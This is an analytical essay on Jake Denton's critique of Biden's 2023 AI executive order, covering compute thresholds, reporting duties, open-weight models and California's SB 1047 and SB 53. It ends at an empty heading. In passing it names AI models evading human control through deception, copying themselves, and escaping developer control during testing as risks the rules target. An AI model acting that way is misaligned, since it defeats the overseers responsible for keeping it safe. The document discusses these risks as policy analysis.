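# Jake Denton's critique of the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI

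## The 2023 order and what Denton said about it

Jake Denton is an American technology-policy analyst who was a research associate in 2023 and 2024 at the Tech Policy Center of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, D.C. He criticized Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. He objected mainly that the order singled out AI models by their size and the computing power behind them, when the government should have looked at how people use them. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

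Denton's work on AI grew out of his broader criticism of large technology companies and China. His Heritage Foundation author page, *Jake Denton*, lists ten items from November 2022 to June 2024. The earliest are about TikTok, WeChat and a Republican lawsuit over alleged censorship by Google, and AI becomes a regular subject only from October 2023. None of the titles mentions the order.

Denton's employer, the Heritage Foundation, did not oppose all AI legislation. When Senator John Thune, a Republican, introduced a bill on transparency for AI in high-risk settings, Kara Frederick, then director of Heritage's Tech Policy Center, praised it in a Heritage statement for balancing accountability with room for innovation. Frederick was stating the center's position, which is at most background to Denton's own.

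### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written directive from the president to federal agencies. It can set policy, give agencies deadlines and direct how they use the powers they already have. It cannot appropriate money, repeal a statute or create a new crime, because those powers belong to Congress. A president can therefore use an executive order to impose a duty on a private company only if an existing statute allows it. The next president can cancel the order by signing another one.

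Section 13 of the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set the usual limits: agencies had to follow existing law and stay within the money Congress had given them, and nobody gained a right to sue the government over the order. The order's definition of "agency" also left out regulators that Congress had made partly independent of the president, such as the Federal Communications Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Where the order covered their fields, it only encouraged them to act.

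Biden issued the executive order when Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law and looked unlikely to pass one soon. *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made this point the day the order was released.

### The principles and the work for agencies

The order opens with eight principles that agencies had to follow in carrying it out:

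1. AI must be safe and secure.
2. The government should promote innovation and competition.
3. It should support workers.
4. AI policy must advance equity and civil rights.
5. Consumer protections continue to apply when a company uses AI.
6. The government must protect privacy and civil liberties.
7. It must manage the risks of its own use of AI.
8. The United States should lead internationally, working with other nations, "including our competitors".

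The principles are broad, and on their own they required nothing of anyone outside the government. Most of the remaining text assigns tasks with deadlines. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body, had 270 days to write guidelines for developing AI safely. These had to cover red-teaming, which means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm. A red team might look for discriminatory answers, behavior the developer did not foresee, or ways a criminal could misuse the system. The Energy Department also had 270 days to plan tools for judging whether a model's outputs could pose a nuclear, chemical or biological threat.

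Other departments got narrower jobs. Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how AI might help someone make weapons of mass destruction. The White House science office had 180 days to design a framework for sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders. The Treasury had to produce a report on AI and cybersecurity at financial institutions, and the Labor Department had to produce best practices for employers. The White House budget office had 150 days to issue guidance on the government's own use of AI. Each agency would have to name a chief AI officer and apply minimum safeguards wherever an AI system affected people's rights or safety. Other provisions covered visas for AI specialists, research programs and help for small businesses. Biden also created a White House AI Council to coordinate the work, with a chair and 28 named officials, from the Secretary of State to the National Cyber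 Director.

Section 4.6 of the order dealt with open-weight models, which Denton wrote about at length and calls "open source". A model's weights, or parameters, are the adjustable numbers that training sets, and anyone can download those of an open-weight model. A person who has them can run the model, alter it and strip out its safeguards. Biden gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public on the risks and benefits of releasing the weights of powerful models and then send him a report with recommendations. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) describes the section as involving only consultation and a report. The section did not restrict the release of any model.

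### The civil-rights provisions

Section 7 deals with discrimination, including algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful or unfair treatment resulting from an automated system. Throughout, it directs agencies to apply existing laws.

In criminal justice, the Attorney General had to coordinate enforcement of federal civil-rights law where AI was involved and call a meeting of the heads of federal civil-rights offices within 90 days. The Attorney General also had to report to the president within a year on AI in sentencing, bail, parole, police surveillance and crime forecasting. In public benefits, the Department of Health and Human Services had to publish a plan for state and local programs that use automated systems, including regular checks for unjust denials and appeals to a human reviewer. The Agriculture Department had to issue similar guidance for the programs it runs.

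The provisions on the wider economy affected private business most directly. The Labor Department had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on AI in hiring, and the housing department had 180 days to issue guidance on tenant-screening software and on housing advertisements that algorithms distribute. The order also encouraged two financial regulators to consider requiring the firms they oversee to check their lending models for bias. These provisions placed no new prohibitions on landlords or lenders, but they showed how federal officials meant to interpret the Fair Housing Act and similar statutes, which can matter a good deal to a firm facing an investigation.

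### What bound private companies

Section 4.2 of the order applied directly to companies and relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry, and demand information from it, for national defense. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses, that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

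A company in this position had to report, on a continuing basis:

- its current and planned training of such models, and how it protected the training process from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what it had done to reduce the dangers they revealed.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total power as well.

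Whether a model counts as a dual-use foundation model depends on what it can do, which a developer may not know before training has finished. The order therefore also set a test that a developer could calculate, based on training compute. This is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, regardless of how fast the computers run. For large language models, engineers commonly estimate it by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own criteria, the reporting threshold for most models was 10²⁶ operations. Denton's objection to "model size and computing power" concerns this part of the order.

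Section 4.2 required companies to report, but did not require them to obtain a license, pass a test or wait for approval before releasing a model.

The order also required the Commerce Department to propose regulations for American cloud providers, which rent out computing power. Providers would have to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. In *House Document 118-75*, Biden informed Congress that he had authorized the department to use emergency economic powers for this purpose. A proposed regulation binds nobody until the agency makes it final, so this part of the order imposed no duty on providers on the day Biden signed it.

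Everything else in the order instructed or encouraged agencies. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in a Georgetown-run database of AI laws and policies, classes the order as applying primarily to the government and not to the private sector. That seems to describe the text accurately, though it understates how some of the assignments could have affected organizations outside the federal government. Agencies that fund life-science research had to make grant recipients buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that followed the screening framework. Officials also had to take steps toward making parts of the AI safety guidelines mandatory for operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids. A critic who feared regulation in 2023 could have pointed to these passages, but agencies had yet to write the rules.

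Two days after Biden signed the order, the Commerce Department announced the federal AI Safety Institute, which the order's text does not mention. The department placed it inside NIST, where it worked on testing and guidelines of the kind the order had assigned. It had no power to license a model or block its release.

### Denton's statements, by date

Five published items bear on what Denton thought of all this.

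- 11 October 2023: Frederick and Denton (2023), in *The U.S., Not China, Should Take the Lead on AI*, argued against working with China on AI. The order did not yet exist.
- 30 January 2024: Denton criticized the order directly in comments to Fox News, which Lee (2024), in *Biden's push to regulate new tech is 'misguided,' expert warns*, published.
- 11 March 2024: In *Big Tech's A.I. Power Grab*, for the magazine Compact, Denton attacked the secrecy of closed AI models. He did not mention the order.
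- 8 May 2024: In *The U.S. Shouldn't Go the Way of Europe on AI*, which the Heritage Foundation republished, he criticized the European Union's AI Act and a partnership between the American and British AI Safety Institutes. He did not mention the order.
- 12 June 2024: In the Heritage Foundation's *California’s Gift to Big Tech* (2024), he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on large AI models. He did not mention the order.

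Denton's only known direct comments on the order are four sentences in the Fox News report. He may have said more in interviews or on social media, but no known article of his is devoted to the order, so much of his position has to be inferred from what he wrote about similar measures.

Denton's four sentences are narrow partly because of their timing. The 90-day deadline for the company reports fell on 28 January 2024. The White House AI Council met the next day, and the Associated Press reported that the administration would begin implementing the reporting rule. Fox News published Denton's reaction on 30 January. He spoke about model size, reporting duties and enforcement because those topics were in the news. He did not mention the civil-rights provisions, the Defense Production Act or open-weight models, but that doesn't show what he thought of them. Lee's report also quoted other people,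 whose views should not be attributed to Denton. For instance, the worry about government censorship came from Christopher Alexander of Pioneer Development Group.

The other articles can fill the gap to varying degrees. The one on California is the best guide, because the original version of SB 1047 used the same figure as the order, 10²⁶, and Denton rejected the idea that a model's size or power makes it dangerous. But the bill would also have created a new state office to enforce its rules, and an objection to that office does not apply to a federal reporting duty.

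The May article concerns an institute that developed alongside the order, so it shows what Denton thought of the government's safety work more generally, but not that he blamed the order for it. The article with Frederick appeared nineteen days before the order, so it cannot be a comment on it, but it objects to Biden's vow to work with "our competitors", a phrase that reappears in the order's eighth principle. It is a small step to infer that Denton and Frederick would have objected to that clause too. The March article is the weakest guide of the four, because it criticizes the conduct of companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Google and contains almost nothing about what the government should require of them.

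## Model size, reporting duties and enforcement

The reporting duties in section 4.2 of the order could begin before there was a model to test, because they covered companies that only intended to build one. Reports went to the federal government, and the Commerce Department ran the collection. Three interim figures in the order's text, which AGORA reproduces, decided who had to report:

- 10²⁶ operations for most models;
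- 10²³ operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA;
- 10²⁰ operations per second for a computing cluster in a single data center, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

The figure for clusters measures speed rather than total operations. A cluster at that limit, running at its full theoretical speed, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

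Under the previous section's approximation (six times parameters times training tokens), training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. This is roughly a sixteenth of the main threshold. A model with a trillion parameters would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

When Biden signed the order, no known model had reached 10²⁶. Henshall (2023) reported in Time, in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, that the research organization Epoch estimated OpenAI's GPT-4 had used about a fifth of that amount. An administration official said at a briefing that the White House had chosen the figure to spare existing models and probably catch the next generation. Heim and Koessler (2024) wrote in *Training Compute Thresholds* that by July 2024 nobody had officially reported a model above 10²⁶, but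 one biology model had probably passed the lower biology threshold of 10²³.

The order required companies to report red-team results, but it didn't require them to run the tests. Until NIST published its testing guidance, a company had to report the results of any tests it "has conducted" for certain dangers, including help with biological weapons, the discovery of software flaws, and a model's ability to copy itself. Heim and Koessler expected this duty to push companies into testing anyway, because reporting no results would look irresponsible.

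### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

Commerce began by sending a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning these models. Major developers and computing providers had answered by the time the department proposed a permanent system that September, according to *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a client note from the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

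The proposal appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. Each quarter, a company would email the Commerce Department if it was carrying out a training run above 10²⁶ operations, or planned to within six months. Owners and buyers of large clusters would have the same duty. The department would send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to respond to requests for clarification. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. The department left the biology models to a separate survey and raised the networking threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second.

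The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It estimated their combined reporting work at 5,000 hours a year.

The maximum penalty for willfully failing to answer a survey of this type is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future With Quarterly Reports*, which doubts that the rule would have "significant bite".

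Commerce apparently never finalized the rule. It was still a proposal in AGORA's copy of *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), collected on 15 November 2024, and Trump rescinded the underlying order two months later. The survey was therefore the only reporting that clearly took place.

### Denton on burdens, loose definitions and ignorant regulators

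Denton made four claims to Lee of Fox News:

- The order's "preoccupation with model size and computing power, rather than actual use case" was misguided.
- It risked "compliance burdens for companies without meaningfully improving accountability or transparency".
- Its "blurred lines and loosely defined reporting requirements" would probably produce "selective, inconsistent enforcement".
- The "substantial information asymmetry between regulators and companies" would probably make oversight ineffective.

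Denton gave no examples in the published comments. The first claim raises the largest question, and the other three are easier to judge once it is clear what the reporting involved.

The reporting burden looks light. If 15 companies equally shared the 5,000 hours the department estimated, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The estimate may be too low, but Heim and Koessler put the cost of renting the chips for a single run of 10²⁶ operations at about $70 million, on optimistic assumptions and without staff costs. A company that can afford this can afford the paperwork. Esube Bekele, who oversaw AI investments at the venture fund In-Q-Tel, said start-ups feared the reporting requirement might be "too much" (The Washington Times, 2024), though those below the thresholds owed no reports.

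Denton's doubts about accountability were better founded. Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, told CNBC that the reports would let her department judge whether companies' precautions were enough, and that it planned to "hold these companies accountable". Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, said that systems had to be safe before release and that companies "need to meet that bar". But Section 4.2 set no safety standard that systems had to meet before release. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, told Henshall it was "totally unclear" what would happen if a model failed its tests. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, thought the government would step in and might even order the company to delete the model. When informed observers disagree this much about the consequences of a bad result, it is fair to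 doubt that the system creates accountability. The reports would have made companies more transparent to the government but not to the public, because Commerce promised to keep them confidential.

His complaint about blurred lines also had a basis in the text. The order defined a dual-use foundation model by its breadth, size and dangerous abilities, but its interim thresholds applied to "any model" trained with more than a certain amount of compute. A specialized biology model could exceed its threshold of 10²³ operations and still be too small or too narrow to fit the definition, and the order gave no instruction for that case. It also gave no method for counting operations. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, warned that this omission left loopholes that developers could easily exploit.

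The Commerce Department proposed fixes for some of this in September. Its proposal counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, defined training to include later fine-tuning, and replaced the vague "intent to develop" with plans for the next six months. It also included a very loose reporting requirement, which let the department ask about anything that raised national-security concerns.

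Denton predicted that enforcement would be selective. Officials had little room to choose who reported, because the trigger was numerical and applied to at most 15 companies. They had far more freedom in the follow-up questions, and could have pressed one company harder than another. But the permanent system apparently never took effect, so nobody can check Denton's prediction against what happened.

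Denton's last claim correctly describes an information asymmetry, since developers know much more about their models than officials do. But compulsory reporting is a standard remedy for this problem, and it makes little sense to count the government's ignorance against a measure meant to reduce it. Toner described the order's logic similarly, saying that companies were admitting they did not fully understand their own systems, so the government was demanding to know more.

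The remedy was only partial, because companies wrote their own reports and chose most of their own tests, and Hooker pointed to a severe shortage of government technical staff who could interpret the results. The duty to report computing clusters helped a little, since it let officials check whether a company had the hardware for an undeclared training run. Denton could reasonably have asked for more expert staff or independent testing, but he proposed neither in his comments to Fox News.

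### Whether compute is a good place to draw a line

Denton's claim about size and use fits section 4.2 much better than it fits the whole order. The order's provisions on hiring, housing, lending and public benefits all concern particular uses. But Fox News was asking about the new reporting duties, so he may have meant only those.

Denton's fullest published statement on the point is his June 2024 article on California's SB 1047, which the Heritage Foundation republished. The article describes 10²⁶ as a number of "Floating Point Operations Per Second", which confuses a total number of operations with a rate. Heim and Koessler give the top speed of one Nvidia A100 chip as 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, about 10,000 chips would perform a total of 10²⁶ operations in a year, but performing 10²⁶ operations per second would take about 320 billion chips. The mistake suggests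 Denton had not looked closely at how the threshold worked, but it does not refute his argument, since a threshold can be badly chosen whatever its units.

Heim and Koessler offer the best defense of the threshold. More training compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, which tends to make the model more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risks. Each of these links is imperfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They still prefer it as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outside party such as a cloud provider can verify it without seeing the model. Developers also can't easily evade the threshold by cutting compute, because that usually makes the model worse. Since compute costs money, a high threshold exempts small developers.

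They concluded that a crude measure should trigger only light duties. A company above the threshold should report and examine its model, and the results should determine whether further safeguards are needed. They judged that the order mostly followed this pattern. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes the same case for registration rules. It argues that a badly placed threshold would create some unintended paperwork for certain companies, while registration would greatly increase what the government can see.

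Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, thought the thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". No government had justified its choice of number. Some known harms, such as toxic text and the leaking of memorized data, grow with scale but appear far below 10²⁶. Better data and training methods were also letting small models beat much larger ones. One of her examples is Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model that easily outperformed the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM.

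That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because it concerns parameters and the order's threshold concerned compute. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, which is more than training a model with 176 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. Denton also spoke of size and computing power together, though a smaller model can take more compute to train. Hooker's broader point still holds. If developers get more capability from each operation every year, a fixed number of operations corresponds to a more dangerous model every year. Heim and Koessler accept this and expected regulators to update the figure, which the order directed Commerce to do regularly.

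Later work has weakened the case for a fixed threshold. In 2024, Heim and Koessler thought improvements made after the main training run were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. Developers then began to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), earlier thresholds would have missed these models even though they were clearly among the most advanced. Part of their improvement comes from extra training, which Commerce's proposed definition would have counted. The rest comes from computation while the model is in use, which the order's threshold did not count.

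*Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that needs 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that reasons longer or makes repeated attempts. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) cautions that an older model may plateau and waste most of the extra computing, but still treats the trend as a big challenge to compute thresholds. Developers can also stay below the threshold by training a small model on a larger one's outputs or reusing parts of existing models, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes.

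A fixed threshold also catches more models as computing gets cheaper. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) counted two public models above 10²⁶ operations in April 2025 and forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. Commerce's estimate of at most 15 companies would probably not have lasted unless the department raised the threshold. In their forecast, a threshold that moves with the largest training run would catch a steadier number of models, with a median of 14 to 16 new ones a year. Hooker favored a moving threshold combined with an index of several measures of risk.

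On this evidence, 10²⁶ was a reasonable trigger for a reporting duty in 2023 but would have been a poor one by 2026 without revision. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what regulators care about and what they can measure, which seems right.

### Regulating use instead

Denton wanted rules on how people use a model, aimed at "specific risks, such as privacy violations". Few other critics of compute thresholds reach that conclusion. Hooker wanted better measures of the model, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* favors regulating the companies that build the most advanced systems. *Beyond Training* describes ways to govern the computing that models do while in use. The 2026 federal review scheme selects models by capability, according to The Blaze.

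For many harms this is the better approach. A landlord can discriminate with tenant-screening software that took almost no compute to train, and a threshold of 10²⁶ would never cover it. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds, but they agree, including on Denton's own example. They write that most AI rules should not depend on training compute, that rules against bias should apply mainly where someone uses a system, and that privacy rules should cover general-purpose models of every size.

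The difficulty comes with general-purpose models. A regulator can write rules for tenant-screening software because its purpose and customers are known. But the same general-purpose model can help with homework, write business software and look for security flaws, and its developer cannot list in advance everything customers will try. Hooker's finding that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will emerge as models grow makes this problem worse for Denton. Nobody can list all of a model's uses before release without knowing what it will be able to do.

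Rules on use also apply to the wrong people for some of the dangers named in the order. Someone who wants a biological weapon will ignore them, and prosecution after an attack comes too late. If a thief copies a model's weights, or a model evades its developer's control during testing, there may be no ordinary user to regulate. Section 4.2 put the duty on developers because only they can act early.

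A supporter of use-based regulation can reply that building such weapons is already a crime, and that rules on models burden every lawful user to stop a few criminals. This is a serious argument against requiring a license to train or release a model, but a much weaker one against the order, which required a handful of companies to report and did not restrict anyone's use of AI. The two approaches can also be combined, as in the European Union's AI Act, which has rules for high-risk uses and separate duties for developers of the largest general-purpose models. Denton criticized that law as well, and he did not explain in his comments to Fox News or his June article how a rule on use would deal with a dangerous ability discovered only after a model's release.

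## Whether such rules favor large AI companies

In his June 2024 article on California's SB 1047, Denton argued that AI regulation protects large companies. He made the same argument more briefly in a May article that attacked lobbying for AI licenses. None of his known comments on the executive order make this argument. In the Fox News report, Lee quoted him on "compliance burdens for companies", but Denton did not distinguish large companies from small ones.

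Denton also discussed the order on the podcast of The Daily Signal, Heritage's news outlet, three days after Biden signed it. The transcript appears in *‘Fog of War’ Intensified by AI and Social Media* (Aschieris, 2023). Denton said the order used ambiguous terms and that Washington lacked people who could interpret the disclosures. He also said it left companies a lot of autonomy, which "isn't necessarily a bad thing". He did not say the order favored the large companies that already lead the market.

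### How rules could entrench large companies

Denton does not spell out the economics in his June article, which the Heritage Foundation republished, but the argument is roughly as follows. A developer covered by a rule has to write reports and deal with a regulator, and much of this work costs the same whatever the developer's size. A large company can afford it, but a start-up or a small group that releases open-weight models may not be able to. Small developers then give up or never start, their customers go to the companies that remain, and those companies gain more control over the technology.

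If compliance costs every developer the same amount, it adds proportionally more to the cost of a smaller project. A $1 million compliance bill adds 10 percent to the cost of a $10 million project, but only 0.1 percent to the cost of a $1 billion project. A size threshold changes this, because developers below it pay nothing to comply.

SB 1047 had such a threshold, but Denton argued that the bill would still cover small developers. His best argument concerned the original bill, which also covered models with "similar performance" to those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. As training methods improve, a much cheaper model could match that performance. But by the time he wrote, legislators had removed this clause and limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Denton replied that the reporting requirements still burdened "developers with meager resources", but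 he did not explain how such developers could spend enough on training to be covered. He also argued that a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, could demand compliance from companies of any size.

Denton's example of Meta's LLaMA models also weakens his argument. He praised them for often rivaling closed models at "a fraction of the computational cost", but a compute threshold exempts models that need little computing. Meta is one of the world's largest technology companies, so a rule that hurts open-weight developers does not necessarily hurt small ones.

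A rule can hurt small companies it does not cover, because many of them build their products on open-weight models that larger companies release. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reports Meta's argument that developers would release fewer such models if they feared liability for everything users did with them. Such liability is a more plausible way for rules to entrench large companies than reporting costs are, but the executive order created no liability.

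### Why Denton worried about concentration

Denton explained his concern in a March 2024 article in Compact, where he wrote that the "real existential threat" from AI was unaccountable technology companies that kept powerful tools to themselves, not a "sentient superintelligence." A business that relies on a closed model also accepts its maker's decisions about what the model may produce, and Denton thought these decisions could change the business's own practices in ways almost impossible to detect. He cited a remark about OpenAI by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, "We are below them, above them, around them," as evidence of Microsoft's ambitions.

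The article attributes this concentration to OpenAI's shift toward profit and Microsoft's $10 billion investment rather than to regulation. This weakens the case that regulation is the main cause.

Denton had favored a more direct remedy in the summer of 2023, when he said on a podcast of The Federalist, a conservative magazine, that the government should break up the largest technology companies. He called antitrust action "a no brainer." He also urged Congress to write rules for AI early, because few businesses depended on it yet and a mistaken rule would do little damage. His later attack on SB 1047 is compatible with that position if the early rules apply mainly to the largest companies, but the order's reporting duty did apply mainly to those companies.

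### Open models and explainable AI

Denton's alternative had three parts, the first of which was open models. In October 2023, Frederick and Denton proposed that American companies voluntarily open-source parts of their AI technology so that outsiders could find and fix possible misuses. They cited OpenAI's 2019 release of a smaller version of GPT-2, an early language model.

The second was explainable AI, methods that show how a model arrived at an answer. Denton told Aschieris that Congress should legislate for this so that an auditor could find out whether an answer rested on, for instance, a fake news story or a discredited academic study. The third was a transparency requirement for some private models. He called this reasonable in the Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Shouldn’t Go the Way of Europe on AI* (2024), but thought it a mistake to scrutinize open-source projects in the same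 way.

Open weights do not make a model explainable, because they neither list its training data nor show why it gave an answer. Denton said that engineers at most AI companies could not explain their models' answers. Developers therefore could not have complied with a law requiring such explanations in 2023, though companies with large research teams would have had the best chance of coming close. By Denton's own reasoning about fixed costs, such a law could have favored incumbents more than the order did.

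Denton also told Aschieris that the order contained no way to audit AI in critical systems. This is too strong, since the order directed NIST to write guidance on evaluating and auditing what AI systems can do, and it required developers of the largest models to report their red-team results. But tests like these examine what a model does without explaining why, so his complaint is fair if he meant that the order provided no way to explain a model's behavior.

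### Whether the argument fits the order

The argument that such rules entrench large companies applies poorly to the order. Commerce's estimate implies 333 hours of reporting a year for each company, which at $200 an hour would have cost about $67,000, or 0.1% of the price of renting chips for one training run at the reporting threshold. The order also required no license, so new companies would not have had to wait for permission to compete.

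Biden's order also directed agencies to promote competition in AI, including by addressing concentrated control of key inputs and stopping dominant firms from putting rivals at a disadvantage. It also set up a pilot program to give researchers access to computing power and data. Denton mentioned neither provision in his known comments.

Other critics did claim that the order favored large companies. Small firms often fine-tune an existing open-weight model, training it further for a particular task. In the Washington Examiner's *Biden’s AI executive order slams small entities* (2023), the software engineer Dylan Dean pointed out that the order did not say whether the operations used to train the original model counted toward the firm's total.

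This gap made no practical difference in 2023. Meta trained the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. That is less than one percent of the 10²⁶ threshold, so a firm that fine-tuned the model would have had to add the other 99 percent itself. The gap would have mattered once someone released an open-weight model above the threshold, because under a cumulative count every firm that adapted it would have owed reports. Commerce presumably did not intend this, since it expected few companies to report, and it could have clarified the point with one sentence in the rule.

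Dan Schneider made a weaker case on Fox News. He wrote that Biden meant to keep AI code closed to the public, and noted that the term "open source" never appears in the order. But section 4.6 covers the subject, using the term "widely available" model weights. Schneider also wrote that the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to begin consulting the public, but 270 days was the deadline for finishing the consultation.

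*The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI* (2024) describes an open letter of 3 November 2023 in which academics, venture capitalists and heads of AI start-ups warned that the order might stifle innovation. They offered to discuss rules that would leave room for open-source AI.

### The Commerce Department's report on open-weight models

The consultation led to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), published that July. NTIA, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, is the part of the Commerce Department that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy. As NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* explains, the agency considered three options:

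- restrict the release of weights;
- keep evaluating the risks, and build the capacity to respond to them;
- accept or promote openness.

NTIA advised against restricting open-weight models "at this time". In a fact sheet, NTIA (2024) said that these models let developers build on earlier work and bring AI tools to small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals. Denton had made much the same argument the month before.

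The agency was less confident than Denton. According to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), it admitted having "relatively little insight" into future models. It also found marginal risk, the danger that open release adds to what people could already do with closed models and other tools, extremely difficult to measure. This uncertainty is a better argument for monitoring than for either a ban or a promise never to restrict anything. The study that Dean and others had feared ended with advice not to restrict open-weight models, though their developers still faced possible restrictions later.

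### What the large companies wanted

The large AI companies that the order may have favored did not all welcome it. The Washington Times (2023) reported that NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, called it a "knee-jerk reaction to wrap AI in red tape" and preferred better enforcement of existing laws. In *Good Intentions, Bad Execution*, a statement on a later Biden order, NetChoice complained that his earlier orders had "restricted AI development". Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was more positive and approved of the 2023 order's emphasis on testing.

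NetChoice's opposition is evidence against the entrenchment argument but doesn't disprove it. Trade groups object to most new requirements, and a company can dislike a rule even if it burdens the company's rivals more.

Denton had better grounds for suspicion about licensing. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress to create an agency "that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* quotes this proposal and calls a license inherently anti-competitive. A start-up that has to stay out of the market while an agency considers its application may run out of money. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman and others of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture", meaning that they wanted to shape the rules to their own advantage. Meta also had an interest in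 the rules, because it was promoting open-weight models.

But Biden did not adopt Altman's proposal, and Altman later dropped it. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by the blogger thezvi, describes Altman as opposing all meaningful regulation by the time he testified in 2025. Microsoft, the main target of Denton's March article, has since published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter in favor of open-weight models. Large companies' positions on regulation and openness have varied with their business interests, and Denton's picture of incumbents united against open models was too simple.

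Federal policy has since moved closer to licensing under Trump. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that his administration created "de facto licensing" in 2026 when it used export controls to force two Anthropic models out of public access. In *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, Heritage's Swanson (2026) calls a centralized partnership between government and "Big AI" the "ultimate threat". Denton's argument applies much better to a government that decides which models a company may release than to one that asks for reports.

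### SB 1047 and SB 53 in California

Denton wrote that Big Tech's "hidden hand" was behind many state AI bills, but it was not obviously behind SB 1047. The Markup reports that Meta and Google wrote to legislators against the bill, while Anthropic offered to support it if they amended it. More than 130 start-up founders also signed a letter opposing it, so many small companies shared Denton's fear, even though supporters said the bill would not cover most of them. Denton's article does not mention CalCompute, a public computing service that SB 1047 would have created as an alternative to the large cloud companies.

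Before passing the bill in August 2024, the legislature made two changes that addressed complaints like Denton's. It dropped the Frontier Model Division, and it limited the developer's duties so that a company fine-tuning someone else's model would take them on only if it spent at least $10 million on the fine-tuning.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His veto message said the bill could give the public a false sense of security by covering only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. This is close to Denton's complaint about size and use. But Newsom did not argue that the bill would entrench large companies, and his point about small models could justify regulating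 more small developers, which Denton would have opposed.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish basic information when they release it and report serious safety incidents to the state. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

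The revenue test addresses the objection about small firms more directly than a compute threshold does, because it measures whether a company can afford to comply. But it exempts a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue from the heavier duties, however dangerous its model. A participant in a Lawfare discussion of privacy laws also noted that monetary thresholds can make start-ups reluctant to grow, though a $500 million threshold should affect few start-ups.

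### Evidence of entrenchment

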